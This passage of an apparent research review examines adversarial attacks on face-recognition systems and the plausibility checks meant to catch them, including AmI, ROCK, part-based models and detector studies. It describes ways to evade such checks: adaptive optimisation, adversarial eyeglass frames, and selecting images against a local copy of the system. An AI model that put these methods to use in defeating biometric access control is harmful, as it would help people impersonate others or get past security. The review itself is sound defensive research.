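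If faces contain such patterns, a recogniser probably uses them on genuine photographs too. For example, a faint skin texture might be more common in pictures of Ann. The recogniser could then identify her correctly from a pattern that nobody can see, and AmI would flag the photograph as suspicious. This may partly explain why AmI rejects about one in ten genuine photographs.

Some attacks may not use real patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which exploit weaknesses in one particular set of network weights. AmI could catch these, because its steered copy behaves like a network with slightly different weights and may not have the same weakness. But almost any disturbance of the network might catch them equally well, whether or not it favoured the eyes and nose.

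The same could be true of many ordinary attacks. An attacker who makes the smallest change that works produces an image that is only just misidentified, so a slight disturbance can restore the right name. AmI might therefore detect fragile answers instead of answers with bad reasons. A good test would be to replace the witnesses with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons and see whether detection falls, but none of the ablations does this. An attack that pushes well past the point where the wrong name wins could also help distinguish the two explanations. AmI should still catch these images if it detects bad reasons, since the eyes and nose are still Ben's, but it should miss some of them if it detects fragility.

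### An attack that ignored the defence

Carlini (2019) tried an attack of this kind in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* and concluded that AmI is not robust.

He chose a wrong name at random and, without taking AmI into account, altered a photograph until the original recogniser gave that name with high confidence. He then checked whether the steered copy gave the same wrong name, and started again if it did not. He always succeeded eventually, after a median of 25 attempts, so AmI detected 0% of the final images. It also wrongly rejected 9.9% of genuine photographs.

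Carlini changed each pixel by at most 0.01, about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255 and a third of what most earlier work allowed. The AmI paper states no limit, and Carlini got this one from its authors in personal communication. He also complained that the paper never specifies what an attacker may know or do, which makes the defence hard to evaluate fairly.

His result conflicts less directly with the published detection rates than it seems to. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that AmI rejected about 97% of attempts. Carlini discarded the images that AmI caught and tested only those that remained, a step that Tao and colleagues did not allow the attacker in their tests.

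How realistic this selection is depends on whether the attacker has his own copy of the system. VGG-Face is public, and Tao and colleagues published AmI's code, so an attacker could test his images on his own computer and show the camera only one that works. Carlini calls the attack oblivious to the defence, but although he made each image without using the defence, he used it to choose among them. An attacker without a copy would have to try his images on the real system and would typically set off about two dozen alarms before one succeeded.

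The attack was also untargeted, meaning that any wrong name would do. That is enough for evasion, but it does not show that Ben could pass for Ann in particular, because Carlini picked a new name at random for each attempt. He expected an adaptive attack to be far more efficient and just as successful, but he did not build one. A defence that fails to stop evasion may also fail to stop someone impersonating a chosen person, but this experiment did not test that.

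In every final image, the eyes, nose and mouth were almost exactly those of the original person. Yet the steered copy of the recogniser, which gives these parts more weight, also identified the face as somebody else's. This weakens the idea that AmI checks which features the recogniser used.

### How much depends on the settings

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) repeated both studies in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. They found that AmI's performance depends heavily on hyperparameters such as β, which are settings its designers choose.

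Ma and colleagues report that AmI could still detect Carlini's attack with different settings, so his result does not hold for every version of AmI.

However, an operator has to use the same settings for every image, because nobody knows in advance which attack, if any, produced it. Settings that catch Carlini's images are useful only if they also catch other attacks and let genuine photographs through.

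A single setting, β, can substantially change how much AmI strengthens a witness's activation. AmI multiplies the activation by ε + 1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ)), with ε at 1.15. The table compares this factor at the published β of 60 and at a much lower illustrative value of 5.

| Activation above the minimum | Factor at β = 60 | Factor at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 3σ | 1.20 | 1.60 |
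| 10σ | 1.30 | 2.01 |

At β = 60, the activation of even a very active witness rises by only about 30%, but at β = 5 it doubles. AmI repeats the strengthening in layer after layer, so the distortions accumulate, and the steered copy may soon stop working as a face recogniser.

A badly distorted copy of the recogniser could give AmI a high detection rate. Suppose the copy misidentified nine out of ten faces. AmI rejects an image whenever the copy and the original disagree, so it would probably catch most adversarial images, whichever features the original had used. But it would also reject about nine in ten genuine photographs that the original had identified correctly. A high detection rate at new settings therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same settings.

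AmI's performance also changes with the operating system and the software library that runs the network. An operator therefore could not rely on the published detection and false alarm rates, and would have to measure them again after moving the system to a new server.

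## The case for recognising from parts instead of adding a check

UnMask and AmI both keep the original recogniser and add a check for signs that it has made a mistake. An attacker who gets past the check faces a recogniser that is as easy to fool as before. Some researchers therefore want the model to find the parts first and decide from those alone, so that an attacker can change the answer only by changing the parts the model finds. Most of their work is on recognising objects, not people.

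Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, blame the way developers train ordinary networks. Developers give the network a picture labelled "bird" but no information that birds have heads and wings, so it may rely on patterns that mean nothing to people. The researchers contrast this with recognition-by-components, a psychological theory that people recognise an object by dividing it into its main parts and working out how they fit together.

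Many computer vision models once worked in a similar way, describing an object as a set of parts in a flexible arrangement. A 1998 model by Burl and others added together how strongly each part detector responded and how plausible the arrangement was. Researchers largely dropped such models because neural networks were more accurate.

### How ROCK scores the parts

ROCK, the model that Li and colleagues built, uses a neural network to find the parts and fixed rules to judge them:

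1. A segmentation network divides the picture into 28 by 28 cells. For each cell, it estimates how likely each part of each category is, such as a bird's head or a cat's leg, and how likely it is that the cell shows only background.
2. For each category, ROCK draws a map of that category's parts. It keeps only the largest connected area of each part, which removes stray cells.
3. It checks which parts touch. A bird's torso, for example, should touch its head and its legs.
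4. It scores every category and chooses the highest.

The score for category c is:

S_c = Σ (N_r · m_r · P_r) / Σ N_r

Both sums run over the category's rules, each of which is for two parts that should touch. m_r is 1 if they do and 0 if not. P_r is the network's confidence summed over all the cells of the two parts. N_r is the number of times the two parts touch in the training pictures, so a rule counts for less if the contact between its parts is often hidden.

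Suppose the rules for a bird are head–torso (N = 900), torso–leg (600) and torso–wing (500). In one picture the legs are hidden, but the head and torso touch with a confidence of 100, and the torso and wing with 120. The bird's score is (900 × 100 + 500 × 120) / 2,000 = 75. An attacker adds faint traces of a cat, which bring the cat's score to 18. If the attacker also breaks the link between the bird's head and torso, the bird's score falls to 30, which is still higher than the cat's. To change the result, the attacker has to damage several links or add much stronger traces of a cat.

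These rules test only whether parts touch, not their size, symmetry or order. If the rules for a face required only that the eyes and mouth each touch skin, a face with its mouth above its eyes would pass.

### ROCK under attack

Li and colleagues used three image datasets. Pascal-Part-C has 10 categories, such as cats and buses, and PartImageNet-C has 125, many of them animal species. The third, Face-Body, contains faces, with labels for the eyes, nose, mouth, ears, hair, skin and neck. But the task is to tell 11,767 faces from 11,767 bodies, and the researchers call it a toy dataset.

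They compared ROCK with three ordinary networks. The attacker knew each model's internals and used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which they adapted to ROCK. Each row of the table shows the percentage of pictures ROCK classified correctly and the highest percentage among the three ordinary networks.

| Pictures | Largest change to a pixel (out of 255) | Best ordinary network | ROCK |
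|---|---|---|---|
| Face-Body | None | 99.9% | 100% |
| Face-Body | 1 | 83.9% | 87.4% |
| Face-Body | 2 | 18.7% | 43.3% |
| Pascal-Part-C | None | 81.7% | 80.7% |
| Pascal-Part-C | 1 | 3.9% | 23.3% |
| Pascal-Part-C | 2 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| PartImageNet-C | None | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| PartImageNet-C | 1 | 4.8% | 9.2% |

ROCK did better under every attack and almost as well on unaltered pictures. But the attacks changed the pictures by much less than the usual 8 levels. At 2 levels, ROCK told faces from bodies less reliably than chance, which is a bad sign for any check that starts by testing whether the picture shows a face.

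Adversarial training made a much larger difference. With it, ROCK classified 17.3% of PartImageNet-C pictures correctly at 8 levels, compared with 14.2% for the best ordinary network trained the same way. ROCK's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 66.7% to 54.5%.

An ablation on Pascal-Part-C, with changes of 1 level, shows where ROCK's advantage comes from. A version that outlined whole objects, without naming parts, classified 14.4% correctly. Naming the parts raised this to 19.4%, and the rules about touching raised it to 27.5%. Weighting the rules by N_r added less than a percentage point.

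The rules therefore seem to contribute most, but they are also the hardest component to test, because a yes-or-no rule gives a white-box attacker no gradient to follow. Li and colleagues designed five attacks to get around this and reported the most damaging result. They also tried black-box attacks, and ROCK again did better than the ordinary networks. A better attack could still show that some of the apparent gain from the rules isn't real.

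### Training the parts and the decision together

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, avoided this problem by using a small neural network instead of rules. A segmentation network labels the parts, and the small network names the object from those labels without seeing the picture. An attacker can calculate each pixel's effect through both networks, so the test results are easier to trust.

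One version of the classifier receives only five numbers for each part: a confidence score, the part's horizontal and vertical position, and its spread in each direction. If p(h) is the share of the part in row h of the picture, then:

centre = Σ p(h) · h

spread = √( Σ p(h) · (h − centre)² )

A head with a quarter of its area in row 2, half in row 3 and a quarter in row 4 has its centre at row 3 and a spread of √0.5, or about 0.7 rows.

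The researchers trained both stages at once on adversarial images, penalising wrong object names and wrong part labels. They then attacked the model with changes of up to 8 levels. These are the results on PartImageNet, with its animals and vehicles sorted into 11 broad groups:

| Training | Ordinary network, unaltered / attacked | Part model, unaltered / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial images | 92.9% / 0.0% | 95.4% / 0.0% |
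| Standard adversarial training | 74.7% / 37.7% | 86.5% / 39.2% |
| Adversarial training set to favour unaltered pictures | 90.6% / 7.7% | 90.8% / 24.1% |

The first row shows that deciding from parts gives no protection against changes of this size unless the model also trains on adversarial images. The segmentation network is itself easy to fool. When Sitawarin and colleagues attacked it directly, its accuracy fell below 10% without adversarial training but stayed above 60% with it.

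Developers usually have to give up accuracy on unaltered pictures to gain resistance to attack. The other two rows show that the part model offers a better trade-off. At about the same accuracy on unaltered pictures, it classified 16 percentage points more of the attacked ones correctly.

Sitawarin and colleagues also trained the same model without part labels, using standard adversarial training. It classified 78.1% of unaltered pictures and 39.9% of attacked ones correctly. Part labels raised accuracy on unaltered pictures to 86.5%, but accuracy on attacked ones was slightly lower, at 39.2%, so in this test they did not make the model harder to attack. Much of the improvement on unaltered pictures may not depend on naming parts. In a similar model, accuracy on these pictures was up to 83.5% with labels that only outlined the whole object, compared with 85.6% with part labels.

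### Part labels for a thousand categories

Both models needed pictures with their parts outlined, and few collections of such pictures existed. Xiao Li, who led the work on ROCK, later led a much larger labelling project, described in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The dataset has 100,000 pictures with outlined parts, 100 for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet-1K, a standard test of object recognition. Fifty people spent about 8,000 hours drawing the outlines. The researchers trained a segmentation network on these pictures and used it to label the rest of ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures.

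They criticise the earlier models, including ROCK, because their developers tested them only on small collections chosen to suit part labels. They also warn that ROCK's yes-or-no step may have made it look more robust than it is. The two-stage design also needs a larger network as the number of parts grows. With 3,308 kinds of part, it needs 60.9 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 25.6 million for an ordinary network. This last criticism hardly applies to faces, which need only about a dozen kinds of part.

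Their own model, MPM, is an ordinary network with a few extra layers that have to predict the parts during training. The developers remove these layers afterwards. Predicting parts is meant to help the network learn useful internal features, but the finished model classifies the object directly, so its decision doesn't pass through the parts as the original idea required.

On a standard test with a strong baseline, part labels helped by a point or two. At changes of up to 4 levels, MPM classified 39.1% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 38.1% for the same network without part labels. Averaged over four types of attack, the figures were 20.8% and 19.3%. Training on only the parts that people had outlined, without the automatic labels, gave 33.0% at 4 levels, worse than using no parts. MPM also beat the published figures for ROCK and the two-stage model on their own categories, but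 Li, Liu and colleagues caution that MPM was trained on different data.

### What carries over to faces

Like UnMask, all these models distinguish categories, which often have different parts, but two people's faces have the same parts. If Ann and Ben were two categories in ROCK, they would have the same rules and nearly the same weights, so a clear photograph of either would satisfy every rule for both. Their scores could then differ only in P_r, the network's confidence that these are Ann's eyes and nose instead of Ben's. The segmentation network would have to recognise people from their parts, and an attacker could fool it as he could any other network. ROCK would also need new part labels and retraining for every person enrolled.

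PartImageNet-C already has some of this difficulty, because its 125 categories fall into eight larger groups, and all members of a group share the same rules. At changes of 1 level, ROCK's lead over the best ordinary network was 4.4 percentage points on PartImageNet-C, compared with 19.4 on Pascal-Part-C. The smaller lead is consistent with the rules helping less when categories share them, although the collections also differ in other ways.

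The two-stage model has a different problem. With the eight kinds of face part in Face-Body, its classifier would receive 40 numbers describing where each part is and how far it spreads. That is probably enough to tell a face from a bus, but not to tell apart thousands of people whose head positions and expressions also vary. Such a recogniser might be fairly hard to fool, because in the examples Sitawarin and colleagues examined, successful attacks changed the names of the parts but left their outlines mostly correct. To identify people accurately, though, the classifier would probably need finer details, such as skin texture or eye colour, which are easier to alter with small changes to pixels.

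*Robustness Out of the Box* (2020) reports a similar trade-off in networks that recognise objects from learned parts and resist attacks that place a patch on the picture. When the classes looked alike, these networks reached about 76% accuracy even after extra training on parts. Combining them with an ordinary network raised accuracy to 93% but made them easier to attack.

MPM's approach would be easier to apply to faces. Developers could keep an ordinary recogniser and make it predict the eyes, nose and mouth during training. The same part labels would work for everyone's face, and CelebAMask-HQ, the source of the faces in Face-Body, already has 30,000 labelled faces. The recogniser would still decide from the whole image, though, and the gains on objects suggest a modest improvement at best.

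### A recogniser that compares patches

No one seems to have published a test of whether a face recogniser that decides from named parts can withstand an adaptive attack, although the literature is so large that one could easily exist. The closest work is *DeepFace-EMD* (Phan and Nguyen, 2021), which compares faces patch by patch. It first uses ordinary embeddings to find the 100 most similar faces in a collection. It then divides each face into a grid of up to 8 by 8 patches and re-ranks the 100 by a mixture of the original similarity and a patch-by-patch distance.

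This distance is the earth mover's distance, the smallest weighted sum of the differences between matched patches over all ways of matching one face's patches to another's. Suppose each face has two patches of equal weight, one showing the eyes and one the mouth. The eye patches differ by 0.1, the mouth patches by 0.3, and any eye patch from any mouth patch by 0.9. Matching eyes with eyes and mouths with mouths gives the smallest sum, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2.

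Phan and Nguyen tested three recognisers on 4,069 adversarial face images made by other researchers. Re-ranking raised the share of correct top matches from 93.5% to 96.6% for ArcFace, from 96.5% to 99.1% for CosFace and from 95.3% to 97.3% for FaceNet. On unaltered photographs, it raised ArcFace's share by only about 0.1 percentage points, so the patches seem to help specifically against adversarial alterations.

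This was an easy test. The attack was weak against these recognisers, which were right more than nine times out of ten on their own. The collection they searched also contained the original of every altered photograph, and a picture is much easier to match to a nearly identical copy than to another photograph of the same person. Nobody designed an attack against the patch comparison, which takes its description of each patch from the same network the attacker is trying to fool.

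The patches are also squares in a grid, which can cut an eye in half. Phan and Nguyen tried giving more weight to patches with more facial landmarks. On unaltered photographs, this gave 98.4% correct matches, compared with the 98.7% they got by weighting all patches equally.

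## The case that an added check can be fooled along with the recogniser

UnMask, AmI and DeepFace-EMD had their best results against attackers who did not take them into account. Critics of plausibility checks expect real attackers to adapt. A check that relies on a feature extractor is another model, with its own decision boundary between the images it accepts and those it rejects. An attacker who knows about the check can look for an image that the check accepts and the recogniser misidentifies.

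In general form, he starts from a photograph x and looks for an altered version x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

L_match(x′) + α · L_check(x′), with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

L_match is large when the recogniser's answer is far from the one the attacker wants, and L_check is large when the check is likely to reject the image. The number α sets how much weight he gives to passing the check. The distance d measures how far x′ is from the original, and ε is the largest change he allows, such as 8 brightness levels per pixel.

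Suppose a door opens when an image's similarity to Ann is above 0.36 and a check gives it a realism score above 0.5. An image made to fool only the recogniser has a similarity of 0.60 but a realism score of 0.30, so the check stops it. But that similarity is higher than the attacker needs. By accepting a similarity of 0.42, he might be able to raise the realism score to 0.55 and pass both tests.

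How much he has to give up depends on the attack. A faint alteration like Ben's already passes a check on parts. The second term matters more when the attack covers part of the face or when the image does not look like a face.

### Images that only software took for faces

In an early experiment on the second of these situations, McCoyd and Wagner (2016, *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*) tested whether an image in which people saw no face could pass a face detector. They had in mind guarded entrances, where a guard would notice a visitor holding up somebody else's photograph but might overlook a notebook with an abstract pattern on its cover.

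The researchers studied the Viola-Jones detector, then the industry standard, which compares the average brightness of rectangular areas and outputs only yes or no. They first blended a face with a cover image. With a picture of granite, the detector stopped finding the face once granite made up more than 16% of the blend, but the researchers could still see it until granite reached 58%. The figures were 8% and 74% for sand, and 45% and 95% for plain grey. No blend hid the face from people while the detector could still find it. Replacing random pixels instead of blending all of them didn't achieve this either.

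A search guided by the detector's output worked. A program made small random changes that made the face more like the cover image, and undid any change that stopped the detector from finding a face. This produced images in which the detector found a face but the researchers did not.

These images stopped working when McCoyd and Wagner showed them on a tablet and filmed them with a webcam. So they simulated the camera's blur, noise and brightness changes during the search, and kept a change to the image only if the detector found the face in all ten simulated captures. The best result looked like abstract dot art on a white background. It passed as a face 97% of the time when shown on the tablet and filmed.

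McCoyd and Wagner relied on their own judgement of what people would notice. Knowing a face was there may have made them quicker to see it, but they also wanted the attack to work. The tablet and webcam stayed in fixed positions inside a low-glare box. They did not test a recogniser, so their image could make a system count an extra person but not necessarily identify one.

Viola-Jones is also much simpler than the neural networks that have since replaced it. A check that used landmarks and face parsing might have rejected the dots. Still, the experiment shows that a detector can assign high confidence to an image that no guard would call a face, and that an attacker can exploit this using only yes-or-no answers.

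### Getting past a "no face alarm"

Wearing a large adversarial pattern helps an attacker fool the recogniser, but the pattern may hide so much of his face that the detector finds none and the system raises a "no face alarm". Singh and colleagues tested whether one pattern could fool the recogniser and still let the detector find a face.

The experiment used five photographs of each of five people, with large eyeglass frames added digitally, and repeated every attack three times. The attack was white-box, and the frame's pixels could take any colour. The table shows the average probability that MTCNN's first network assigned to a face being present, and how often the impersonation fooled the whole system.

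| Subject | No frame | Frame with random noise | Optimised frame | Success against the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 100% |

The frame with random noise made the faces undetectable. The optimised frame covered just as much of the face, yet for all five people the detector was more confident than it had been about the bare face. The recogniser on its own gave the wrong name every time, so the failures with subject 2 presumably came from the detector, although the paper also reports that every image was detectable. When the attack aimed for evasion instead of impersonation, it succeeded every time for all five people.

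This was a small test of one recogniser and one detector, with no camera between the attacker and the system. A face detector is also a cruder check than a test of each part of the face. But a stricter check could not simply reject large frames, because many genuine users wear glasses.

In the same experiment, attacks that Singh and colleagues aimed at only the detector or only the recogniser also fooled the other less than half the time. So even a crude check can stop many attackers who ignore it. The researchers also suggest training detectors on the new images so that they learn to reject them.

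### Why earlier detectors failed

Training a detector on adversarial images had already worked poorly for other kinds of images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods on handwritten digits and small colour photographs of objects, and got past all ten. Against attacks tailored to them, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little and two helped only on simple pictures.

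One of the ten detectors was a neural network that read the inner layers of the classifier. It caught 99% of simple attacks. The best version caught 81% of attacks by a stronger method that didn't take the detector into account, with a false alarm rate of 28%. An attack designed for the detector defeated it completely. Detectors built from a second neural network were the least effective kind. This didn't surprise Carlini and Wagner, since an attack that can fool one network can plausibly fool two. The same reasoning applies to a feature extractor.

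Some detectors relied on a quirk of the test images. The digit images had black borders, and typical attacks left faint marks there, so a statistical test could separate altered digits from genuine ones. This difference disappeared on colour photographs.

Other defences looked strong because they made the attacker's usual method fail. White-box attacks follow a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to get closer to the attacker's goal. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine recent defences depended on making this gradient useless. They broke six completely and one partly, mostly by using a smoother calculation where the gradient failed. A plausibility check with yes-or-no rules like ROCK's could look stronger than it is for the same reason.

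Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks of their own, but these attacks were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, although nearly all had come with such tests. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence.

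The most carefully tested defence gave each class of object its own detector, trained on adversarial images. Its designers reported that, at a false alarm rate of 5%, it withstood attack on 30% of pictures. The new attack cut this to 11%. Another version of the defence fell from 55% to 37%, which is worse than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

Tramèr and colleagues also stress that nobody can automate this kind of testing, because each defence needs an attack made for it. A new check may therefore survive for years only because no skilled attacker has tried it. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. None of the broken defences checked facial parts, so their failures are a reason to be suspicious of such a check but do not prove that it would fail.

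### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that anyone with a detector that resists changes up to a distance ε can build a classifier that resists changes up to ε/2, though the classifier would be very slow. Many researchers had assumed that detecting an adversarial image was easier than classifying it correctly.

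Take a system that can either name a person or reject the image, and suppose it is robust on a photograph of Ben for changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel. This means that it names Ben on the original photograph and, on every image within 8 levels of it, either names Ben or rejects. A classifier that never rejects, and that withstands changes of up to 4 levels, then works as follows:

1. Give the altered image to the system. If the system accepts it, use the name it gives.
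2. If the system rejects it, search all images within 4 levels of the altered one until the system accepts one, and use that name.

The attacker's image is at most 4 levels from the original. If the system accepts it in step 1, it must name Ben, because the image is within 8 levels of the original. If the system rejects it, the search in step 2 will find at least one image, because the original photograph is within 4 levels of the attacker's image and the system accepts it. Any other image that the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, so the name is again Ben. For example, the attacker might raise a pixel's brightness from 100 to 104. The search then covers 100 to 108, all within 8 of the original value.

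The classifier is impractical because it has to search too many combinations. Each pixel can take nine values, so ten pixels alone give about 3.5 billion. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and researchers know of no way to use extra computing time at this stage to gain robustness. An excellent detector would therefore be as surprising as an excellent classifier, and classifiers have improved slowly.

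Tramèr used this to test the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far better than any known. In one case, the implied classifier would be 75% accurate under attack, while the best known classifier was 30% accurate under attacks of the same strength. Either the detector was an unrecognised breakthrough, or its designers had tested it with attacks that were too weak. Other researchers later broke several of the 14.

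The theorem also works in reverse, so a classifier that resists changes of ε/2 yields a slow detector that resists changes of ε. Detection is therefore still useful, because the option to reject can give resistance to changes about twice as large. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern. One classifier was provably right on 39% of pictures for changes of up to 4 levels, and a system that could also reject reached 37% for changes of up to 8 levels.

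The proof applies only to images close to a genuine photograph. It needs an original with a known right answer, and a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two images is never more than the distance through a third. A brick wall or a pattern of dots is not within 8 levels of any photograph of a person, so a check could reliably reject such images without implying a breakthrough in classification.

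Stickers and printed glasses also fall outside the proof, because researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, which is not a true distance. Two small patches, added one at a time in opposite corners, make a change that no single small patch can make. The theorem therefore counts most against a check that claims to catch faint alterations.

### What passing the check costs

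Defenders can reply that a check is useful even if a determined attacker can pass it. If passing requires larger changes, people may notice them, or the changes may no longer fit on a sticker or a pair of glasses. Carlini and Wagner measured this added difficulty by comparing the average size of the change their attacks needed with the average size needed against the same kind of classifier without a detector.

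| What the detector did | Pictures | Change the attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| Added an "adversarial" class to the classifier | Digits | 10% larger |
| Read the classifier's inner layers with a second network | Colour photographs | 34% larger |
| Compared the image with training images in an inner layer | Digits | 86% larger |
| Switched off neurons at random and compared the answers | Digits | 80% larger |
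| Switched off neurons at random and compared the answers | Colour photographs | About five times as large |

Fooling the detector as well required larger changes to the images, and considerably larger ones for the random method. On colour photographs, people still could not see even the fivefold change, because the original attack altered the images so little. On digits, the changes in the third and fourth rows were becoming noticeable. The detector in the third row did not work at all on colour photographs, where it rated 80% of adversarial images as more normal than the originals.

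Nobody seems to have measured how much harder it is to fool a check on facial parts as well as the recogniser. For a faint alteration, the added difficulty may be close to zero. For large frames, the only sign of it in the results of Singh and colleagues is the lower success rate with one of the five people.

### Keeping the check secret

An attacker who does not know what the check is cannot easily include it in his search. Recent work on faces supports this reply. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025), attacks succeeded almost every time when the system used the same face detector as the attacker, but success fell by up to 78% when it used a different one. The two detectors crop the face differently, so the recogniser receives a slightly different picture from the one the attacker prepared.

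But attackers can prepare for differences they have not seen. Parlayıcı and colleagues took images that researchers had altered to keep people from being recognised, and re-scored them with three recognisers that none of the attacks had targeted. The alterations were much less effective when each recogniser prepared its input in its own way. A proposed remedy removed this loss for one recogniser and reduced it for the other two.

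Keeping a detector's exact settings secret gave little protection in tests by Carlini and Wagner. They trained a substitute detector on different pictures and attacked that instead. For one defence, 98% of the resulting images also fooled the real system, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. The attacker in these tests did know the type of detector, which a company could try to hide.

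The system would also have to hide the check's results, because McCoyd and Wagner needed to know only whether each input passed. But their search took thousands of steps, so a door that refuses further attempts after five failures would stop it unless the attacker had his own copy of the software, as Carlini did with AmI.

### Cameras and several checks

An attacker loses control over individual pixels when the image has to pass through a camera. McCoyd and Wagner's first images failed on film. Their later ones were easier for people to notice, and the version disguised as granite never worked, because the detector stopped finding a face on film after 6,000 steps while people could still see one until about step 9,000. Physical capture therefore makes attacks harder and sometimes defeats them, but it does not rule them out. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*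 (2025) reports physical patches that evade recognition, though in a controlled environment.

Defenders could also combine several checks. Three checks that each miss one attack in ten would together miss only one in a thousand if their mistakes were unrelated. This calculation does not apply to an attacker who searches for an image that passes all three, because he is not submitting images at random.

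Combining conditions makes an attacker's search harder. Tramèr and colleagues note that balancing even two terms can be difficult, and one detector they studied used two tests that its designers expected to conflict. It rejected an image if random noise changed the classifier's answer, which suggests a fragile result, and also if a deliberate attack had too much difficulty changing the answer, which suggests an unnaturally confident one. The researchers still found images that passed both tests, between the original picture and a confidently misclassified version of it.

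Adding tests can weaken a detector. Another defence compared the classifier's scores before and after adding noise. It caught 17% of the images in an adaptive attack when it used one kind of noise, but only 10% when it used ten, because each test had to be more lenient to keep the overall false alarm rate the same. If designers do not relax the tests, the detector can reject too many genuine images. One detector that Carlini and Wagner examined accepted an image only if it passed every test in a series, and their reconstruction of it rejected 92% of genuine digits and 98% of genuine colour photographs.

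Checks that examine quite different things should be harder to fool together than ten versions of one test. *Ghost Attack* (2026) reports getting past three different kinds of system at once, using a physical attack in front of a camera. It uses Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects an image into the viewer's line of sight, to place a reflection between the person and the camera. The attack, built from consumer electronics, fooled five open-source recognisers at a high rate. It also evaded detectors for masks or printed photographs, and others for pictures blended from two people's faces. But those detectors look for traces of particular kinds of fraud, not for faults in the eyes, nose or mouth, and a reflection over a living face could well leave such faults.

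## Do adversarial face images have unrealistic features?

Adversarial images range from coloured static to convincing portraits. A check on facial parts can only catch images whose parts are missing, misplaced or misshapen, so its value depends on which kinds attackers use.

### Images with no face in them

In the classic study *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested whether a network could be confident about an image in which people recognised nothing. Their program changed images at random and kept the changes that made the network more confident that they belonged to a given category.

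In fewer than 50 rounds, the program produced meaningless images that a network for reading handwritten digits labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories was harder to fool with images that looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds its median confidence was 21.59%, although in 45 categories it gave an image at least 99% confidence. When the program drew regular patterns instead, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for natural photographs.

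Many of these patterns contained a real feature of the category without the rest of the object. One image that the network classified as a baseball had red stitching on a white background. Other images repeated a feature many times, and removing some of the copies often slightly lowered the network's confidence. The researchers concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than how a whole object fits together.

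A part check tests how the whole face fits together, so it would reject both static and a pattern of twelve eyes. It also wouldn't need training on absurd images, an approach that failed with the digit network. The researchers retrained that network many times to recognise the images that had fooled it, but each time they could make new ones that fooled it again.

However, none of these images was a face. The networks also had to divide their confidence among a fixed list of categories, while a modern recogniser returns an embedding, so the 99.99% figure is weak evidence about face recognition. McCoyd and Wagner's dot pattern, which got past an older face detector, is more direct evidence that such images can threaten a face system.

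### Images changed beyond recognition

In an ordinary attack, the picture looks the same to people but the model's answer changes. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, studied the reverse, in which the picture changes obviously but the answer stays the same. If f is the model's answer and h is a person's answer, then:

Ordinary attack: f(x′) ≠ f(x) and h(x′) = h(x)

Type I attack: f(x′) = f(x) and h(x′) ≠ h(x)

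Type I attacks are named after the Type I error in statistics, which is a false positive. They exploit features that people use and the model leaves out, whereas ordinary attacks exploit features that the model uses and people don't.

For example, suppose points at a distance of 0.8 from the centre belong to one class and points at a distance of 1 belong to another, but a model uses only the first two of three coordinates. Moving a point from (0.8, 0, 0) to (0.8, 0, 0.6) increases its distance to √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, so its true class changes. The model still gives the same answer because the first two coordinates are unchanged. Tang and colleagues built a larger version with 100 coordinates and a model that could use only 90 dimensions. It made fewer than one error per 10,000 random test points, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the weakness.

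A Type I face image can look realistic. Tang and colleagues created their images with a generator and used another network to keep the results close to what that generator normally produces. Their method can turn a photograph of Ann into a realistic picture of somebody else that the recogniser still matches to Ann. A part check would give no grounds for rejecting it. They report that most of their images passed detectors designed for ordinary attacks.

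Sun, Chen and colleagues, in *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, produced meaningless images, but they attacked an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. They turned face photographs into noise while keeping the rebuilt faces nearly the same. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the altered inputs differed from the originals by 0.308 on average, while the rebuilt faces differed by only 0.029. The FaceNet distance between the rebuilt faces was 0.453, well below the 1.2 limit for counting two faces as the same person.

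This could be a problem for defences that rebuild a face before recognising it, as Zhou and colleagues' manifold projection does. An attacker might submit noise that the defence rebuilds into a clean picture of Ann before recognition. A part check would have to examine the original input, since the rebuilt face would look fine.

Comparing the input with its rebuilt version should also expose this attack. The autoencoder's usual error on faces was 0.040. By the triangle inequality, the noise must have differed from its rebuilt version by at least roughly 0.308 − 0.040 − 0.029 = 0.239, about six times the usual error.

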